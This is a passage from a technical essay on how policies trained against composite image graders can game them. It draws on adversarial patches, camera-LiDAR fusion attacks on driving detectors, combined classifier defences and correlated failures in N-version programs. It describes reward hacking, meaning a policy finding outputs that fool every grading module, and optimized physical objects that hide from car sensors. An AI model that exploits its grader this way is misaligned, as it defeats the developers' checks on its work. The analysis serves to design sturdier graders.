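The largest difference is which detector mistakes earn a reward. Most of these patches hide an object that is present. A grader such as GenEval's usually rewards a picture when the detector finds the requested objects, so a policy that learned to hide them would lose reward. Hiding an object could help only if the grader penalised its presence, for example because the prompt asked for fewer objects or forbade one. The teddy-bear patch shows that optimization can also make a detector more likely to report an absent object, but the experiments with several detectors did not measure how easily this happens.

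The patch results are also weaker evidence about policies because an attacker can set the pixels directly, whereas a policy is unlikely to sample a precise pattern by chance. The same is true of attacks on text readers. Suppose an image generator would draw a working adversarial pattern once in a trillion pictures, and that the pattern earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. A training run of 3,000 steps with 256 pictures per step would sample 768,000 pictures, so the policy would almost certainly never produce the pattern.

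A KL penalty is another obstacle. By the formula in the first section, the best policy with β at 0.2 would draw this pattern about once in seven billion pictures. With β at 0.04, it would draw it about 7% of the time, but training would still have to find the pattern first. Finding it is easier if weaker versions also raise the reward, so a module that returns a detailed confidence score may be easier to exploit than one that only passes or fails an image. The smoothness and printability terms in a patch's loss also restrict what optimization can produce, but unlike the KL penalty, they don't favour pictures that a generator would already make.

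Adversarial patches can be effective even when the attacker has no access to the detector's gradients. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the detector's scores. It tries random changes to the pixels, estimates from the scores which direction of change helps, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. It suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases, with patches that covered a median of 8.3% of the image. GRPO also uses only scores, but it changes the generator's parameters instead of the pixels of one image.

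Uneven pressure doesn't require gradients either. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) applied worst-case weighting to classifiers using only their outputs, and the learned weights reflected how hard each combination of classifier and image class was to fool. The patch evidence applies more directly to training that uses the grader's gradients, as Ba and colleagues' method did.

Some other differences are unimportant. A patch has a fixed goal, but so does a policy trained against an unchanging grader. Patches that work on many photographs resemble a policy's habits more closely than single-image attacks do. Patches lose some effectiveness when printed and photographed, but this doesn't matter for a grader that receives digital images.

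The effects of combining losses carry over best to policy training because they depend on the objective rather than the optimizer. Averaging detector scores has the same weakness as averaging reward models, since fooling one detector can be enough to produce a good average. If a grader takes the minimum score instead, the policy is trained to improve its lowest score, just as an attacker using worst-case weighting works on whichever detector is hardest to fool.

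Taking the minimum score stops a policy from gaining reward by fooling only one redundant detector, but any exploit that succeeds will tend to fool all of them. In the T-shirt experiments, worst-case weighting reduced the gap between the two success rates from 28 points to 6. Disagreement between detectors would therefore give developers less warning of an exploit. Disagreement is more likely to reveal the problem when the scores are averaged, as it did when Coste and colleagues trained on the average score of five reward models.

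Developers can also use patches to choose detectors for redundancy before training begins. They could optimize a patch against each candidate and test it on the others. If patches transfer strongly between two detectors, that would be a reason not to count them as independent checks. Weak transfer would be less informative, because two detectors that respond differently to a patch may still both ignore a distorted hand or a missing background.

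## Sensor fusion and combined defences in security research

One patch can fool two detectors partly because both use the same pixels. Many self-driving cars combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A sticker changes the camera image but hardly affects the laser distances, so engineers have treated sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) as a defence against attacks on any one sensor.

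The protection sensor fusion offers depends on the stage at which the system combines the data. In decision-level fusion, separate camera and LiDAR detectors identify objects and a rule combines their outputs, much as a composite grader combines verdicts. In feature-level fusion, a single neural network merges the sensor data before detecting any objects, so there are no separate verdicts to combine.

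The attacker's aim matters too. Suppose a camera detector misses 5% of pedestrians, a LiDAR detector misses 20%, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian misses 1% of them, while a car that waits for both reports misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. An attacker has to fool both detectors to hide a pedestrian from the car that brakes on either report, but only one to make it brake for a phantom pedestrian.

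Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving systems and found that most targeted a single sensor. Few examined the fusion step, although it is supposed to provide the protection.

### Attacks through the camera alone

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six models that fuse camera and LiDAR data, mostly at the feature level. They changed only the camera's input because a printed patch is cheap, while attacks on LiDAR had required laser equipment or industrial 3D printers. They expected the camera to be the harder route, since these models depend more on LiDAR. The experiment therefore shows how much damage an attack on the camera alone can do, but not which sensor an optimizer would favour if it could change the input to both.

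The attack first used an optimizer to search for the parts of the image where changes hid the most objects, with a penalty to keep the changed area small. In four models, the sensitive areas lay mainly on the objects. In the other two, both named BEVFusion, they covered the whole scene, including the road. The researchers then optimized one patch to lie on the road, 7 metres ahead of the car, and another to hang on the back of a particular vehicle.

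The table covers the five models whose accuracy the paper lists both with and without the camera. The accuracy columns give mAP on a standard benchmark. The last two columns show how much the road patch lowered mAP in one test scene and how much the vehicle patch lowered the model's confidence in its target in another scene.

| Model | LiDAR alone | LiDAR and camera | Fall from road patch | Fall from vehicle patch |
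|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 57% | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 38% | 69% |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | None | 79% |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | None | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | None | 83% |

The camera added only 0.007 to DeepInteraction's accuracy, yet a patch visible only to the camera cut the model's confidence in the target by 83%. The patch would not have affected a LiDAR-only version. BEVFusion-MIT gained the most accuracy from its camera and lost the least confidence. A sensor's contribution to ordinary accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the harm an attack on it could do. The untouched LiDAR data also gave little protection, since DeepInteraction's 83% drop was close to the 90% drop in a model that used only cameras.

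Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which each fused feature is a weighted sum of camera and LiDAR features. If an attack changes one camera feature by Δ, the fused feature changes by

weight of the camera feature × Δ

With a weight of 0.2 on the camera and 0.8 on LiDAR, a change of 4 in the camera feature has the same effect as a change of 1 in the LiDAR feature. A low weight gives little protection if an attacker can produce large changes. Readability similarly gained influence over the translation policy through the spread of its scores rather than through its weight.

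The road patch worked only on the two models whose image networks were transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects, so its vulnerability to a distant patch came largely from how it processed images. The attacks were white-box, and the road patch lost almost all its effect at 10 metres.

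In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five camera-radar fusion models. For one object detector, CRN, the heaviest Gaussian blur on the camera lowered mean average precision (mAP) by 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by 3%, and the most harmful radar disturbance, which gave the points badly wrong distances, lowered it by 8%. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' reliance on dense camera features and to filters that discard doubtful radar points.

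These results fit the claim that the most influential module matters most, but nobody optimized the disturbances, and a given amount of blur has no exact equivalent in missing radar points. They also show a drawback of giving a module little influence. The radar's small influence limited the harm from errors in its data, but also limited how much correct radar data helped when the camera failed.

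### One object that both sensors miss

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a camera and a LiDAR sensor with a single object. They reasoned that if an attack leaves any sensor untouched, some fusion rule could always rely on that sensor. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the distances the LiDAR measures, so they optimized the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, then 3D-printed some of them.

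The attack targeted detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems that use decision-level fusion. The optimizer minimised the sum of the camera and LiDAR detectors' confidence, plus terms that kept the shape smooth and printable. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. In 100 recorded driving scenes, the cone and the bench succeeded every time and the toy car succeeded 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the detectors.

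In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The researchers also printed a cone at about one seventh of full size and photographed and scanned it on a miniature road. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions.

Random changes to the cone's surface, about as large as the optimized ones, fooled both detectors only 8% of the time. A genetic algorithm, which used the detectors' scores but not their gradients, fooled both 9% of the time after trying 2,000 shapes per scene. Joint failures might therefore be hard to find without gradients, and a policy in training also receives only scores.

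A newer attack shows that the choice of search space can matter more. In *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a language model edited the prompts of a text-to-3D generator to change a pedestrian's clothing, outline and carried items. After each edit, it received only the confidence scores of a camera detector and a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data. With 100 edits per scene, the pedestrians escaped both detectors 64% of the time. The comparison with the earlier work is rough because the objects and detectors differed. But editing prompts for a generator is closer to what a policy does than moving thousands of points on a surface.

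The paper lists how often each detector missed the pedestrian and how often both did. The last column of this table multiplies the two separate rates, which gives the joint rate to expect if the errors were independent:

| How the pedestrian was made | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
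| Random edits, same number of tries | 14.1% | 35.0% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| Optimized against the camera detector | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| Optimized against the fusion detector | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Optimized against both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% | 65.3% |

On ordinary pedestrians, the two detectors failed together 1% of the time, exactly as often as independence predicts. Optimization raised the joint failure rate to 64% by raising the individual error rates to 68% and 96%, which together guarantee a joint rate of at least 64%. The errors were still no more correlated than chance. Independence on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of how two modules will behave under optimization.

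Attacking one detector left the other nearly as reliable as before. The rate at which both missed the pedestrian rose sharply only when the attack had to fool both, just as a policy must satisfy every module when a grader requires all of them to pass. The loss function helped by counting each detector's confidence only above its threshold for reporting an object, so once one detector had missed the pedestrian, further edits concentrated on the other.

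Removing the requirement that the pedestrian look natural raised the joint rate from 64.0% to 80.4%, and the shapes moved three times as far from those of real pedestrians. A KL penalty restricts a policy in a similar way to how this requirement restricted the shapes.

### Combined defences for image classifiers

Researchers have also combined several weak defences around one image classifier, hoping they would add up to a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They distinguished a static attacker, who prepares images without considering the defence, from an adaptive attacker, who includes the defence when optimizing the images.

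One of the combinations, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the three predictions differ too much, it flags the image as an attack. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy in distinguishing ordinary images from a static attacker's images, but an adaptive attacker evaded it on every image tested.

He et al. therefore measured how much an attacker had to change an image. Distortion is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, the attack needed an average distortion of 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the full combination. On small colour photographs, the averages for the same three cases were 0.21, 0.95 and 0.60.

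On photographs, the combined defence appears weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the attack on colour reduction missed some smaller changes that would have worked. An image that gets past the combination must receive nearly the same prediction in all three versions, so it should usually fool colour reduction too. Such figures show that an attack of a certain size exists, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

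Another defence combined three detectors of adversarial images that different teams had designed separately. It rejected an image if any detector flagged it. This raised the distortion an attack needed only from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small for people to notice. The researchers then built images to fool each detector alone and tested them on the others.

| Images built to fool | Fool the image detector | Fool the inner-layer detector | Fool the density detector |
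|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The image detector examines the picture itself, the inner-layer detector examines the classifier's internal activity, and the density detector checks whether that activity resembles what ordinary images produce. The density detector added little protection, because images that fooled either of the others nearly always fooled it as well. But it did not make the combination easier to fool, because an attack still had to get past the other two. The combination was slightly stronger than its strongest part, so the claim that ensembles of weak defences are not strong does not imply that a system is only as strong as its weakest part.

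*ATHENA* (2020) reports more encouraging results from training many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combining their predictions, for example by majority vote. Two or three alterations rarely covered every kind of attack, but those in larger and more varied sets could complement one another. Similarly, in *AdROD*, described in the previous section, it was harder to optimize a patch against more of the generated detectors.

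Recent work on patches also tests defences against adaptive attackers. *AdROD* and *SpaNN* were both tested against attacks optimized with the defence included. Results without such a test are less reassuring. Cao and colleagues found that smoothing the sensor data cut their attack's success from 100% to 66%, but they did not optimize the objects against the smoothing, and they warn that adaptive attacks can bypass this kind of defence.

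A policy in training behaves like an adaptive attacker, because training optimizes it against every module that affects its reward. A fixed list of known exploits, such as the 13 kinds of worthless answer used to test mathematics judges, resembles a static attacker.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers had to consider whether errors were independent long before they used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. If the programs fail independently, a wrong majority should be very rare.

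*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

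The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99.03% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their separate failure rates if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs overlapped far more than the tenfold average. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, from the other university, failed on every one of those cases. Independence predicts less than one joint failure for this pair. Program 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it shared only 36 with program 8. It would therefore have been a much better second check on program 8 than the far more accurate program 20, so accuracy was a bad guide to which program to pair with program 8.

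Programs that failed on the same case did not always give the same wrong answer. Each program produced 241 results per case, and an error in any of them counted as a failure, so a vote among the programs might still have caught some of these joint failures.

The students had worked separately, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult. Several forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Judge models built from similar data may likewise fail on the same difficult cases, even if their developers never communicate.

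The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to its critics. The researchers concluded only that N-version programming can be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, not that it is useless. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by separate students.

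Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Even modest targets need large tests. To show with 95% confidence that three text modules all accept fewer than 0.03% of the same misspelled signs, a developer would need to test about 10,000 misspelled signs and find none that all three accept.

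### Correlated errors in the shop-sign grader

That figure of 0.03% is the earlier product of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, which assumes that the three modules' errors are independent. Suppose instead that a share s of misspelled signs has a fault that all three modules always miss, such as two swapped letters in the middle of a long word. If each module keeps its overall error rate and the remaining errors are independent, the probability that all three accept a misspelled sign is

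s + (1 − s) × product of (module's rate − s) / (1 − s)

| Share with the common fault | All three modules accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2.00% |

A fault that occurs on one in a thousand misspelled signs more than quadruples the joint error rate without changing any module's own error rate, so a developer who tested the modules separately would see no difference.

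The common fault also changes which repair is worthwhile. Suppose s is 1%. If a developer cuts the worst module's error rate from 30% to 15% but leaves the common fault alone, the joint rate falls only from 1.012% to 1.006%. If the developer instead teaches any one module to catch swapped letters, the joint rate falls to about 0.012%, even though this repair would lower the second module's own error rate only from 5% to 4%.

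Training can make the error that all three modules miss much more frequent. Signs with swapped letters always pass, while nearly all other misspelled signs fail, so a policy that produces both will tend to shift towards swapped letters. If half of its misspelled signs come to have swapped letters, the three modules together will accept about 50% of all its misspelled signs.

### When the weakest module sets the limit

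If one module's acceptance is enough for the reward, a composite grader fails when any module wrongly accepts an answer. This happened in the mathematics hybrid, where the judge accepted a lone brace and the strict rule could not prevent it.

A grader that requires every specialist module to pass can still be only as secure as its weakest module, because only one module checks for each fault. An attacker who can produce any fault will choose the one whose module is easiest to fool. Adding a second text reader would make spelling errors harder to hide but wouldn't help detect pictures in the wrong style.

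The weakest-link argument depends on the attacker being able to reach every module. Security researchers often assume this, since a determined attacker can try each module in turn. Cheng and colleagues also considered cost and chose the sensor that was cheapest to attack. A policy's reach is limited by its outputs, since it cannot exploit a flaw that they never trigger.

When an output must pass every one of a set of redundant modules, the false-positive rate on any fixed set of wrong outputs cannot exceed that of the strictest module, which is 2% in the shop-sign example. A weak extra module can be useless, as the density detector nearly was, but it cannot let through a wrong output that the other modules reject. This guarantee does not hold for averaged scores, where one module's overly high score can offset another's rejection, or for feature-level fusion, where the camera gave attackers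 a way in that a LiDAR-only model would not have.

Extra layers make a grader harder to fool when the modules accept different wrong outputs and when changes that fool one module do not also help fool another. They can also cause the grader to reject more correct outputs. If each of three modules independently rejects 5% of correct pictures, a grader that requires a pass from all three rejects 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. In training, those rejections can push a policy away from good work, as the text reader's low scores for slanted lettering could.
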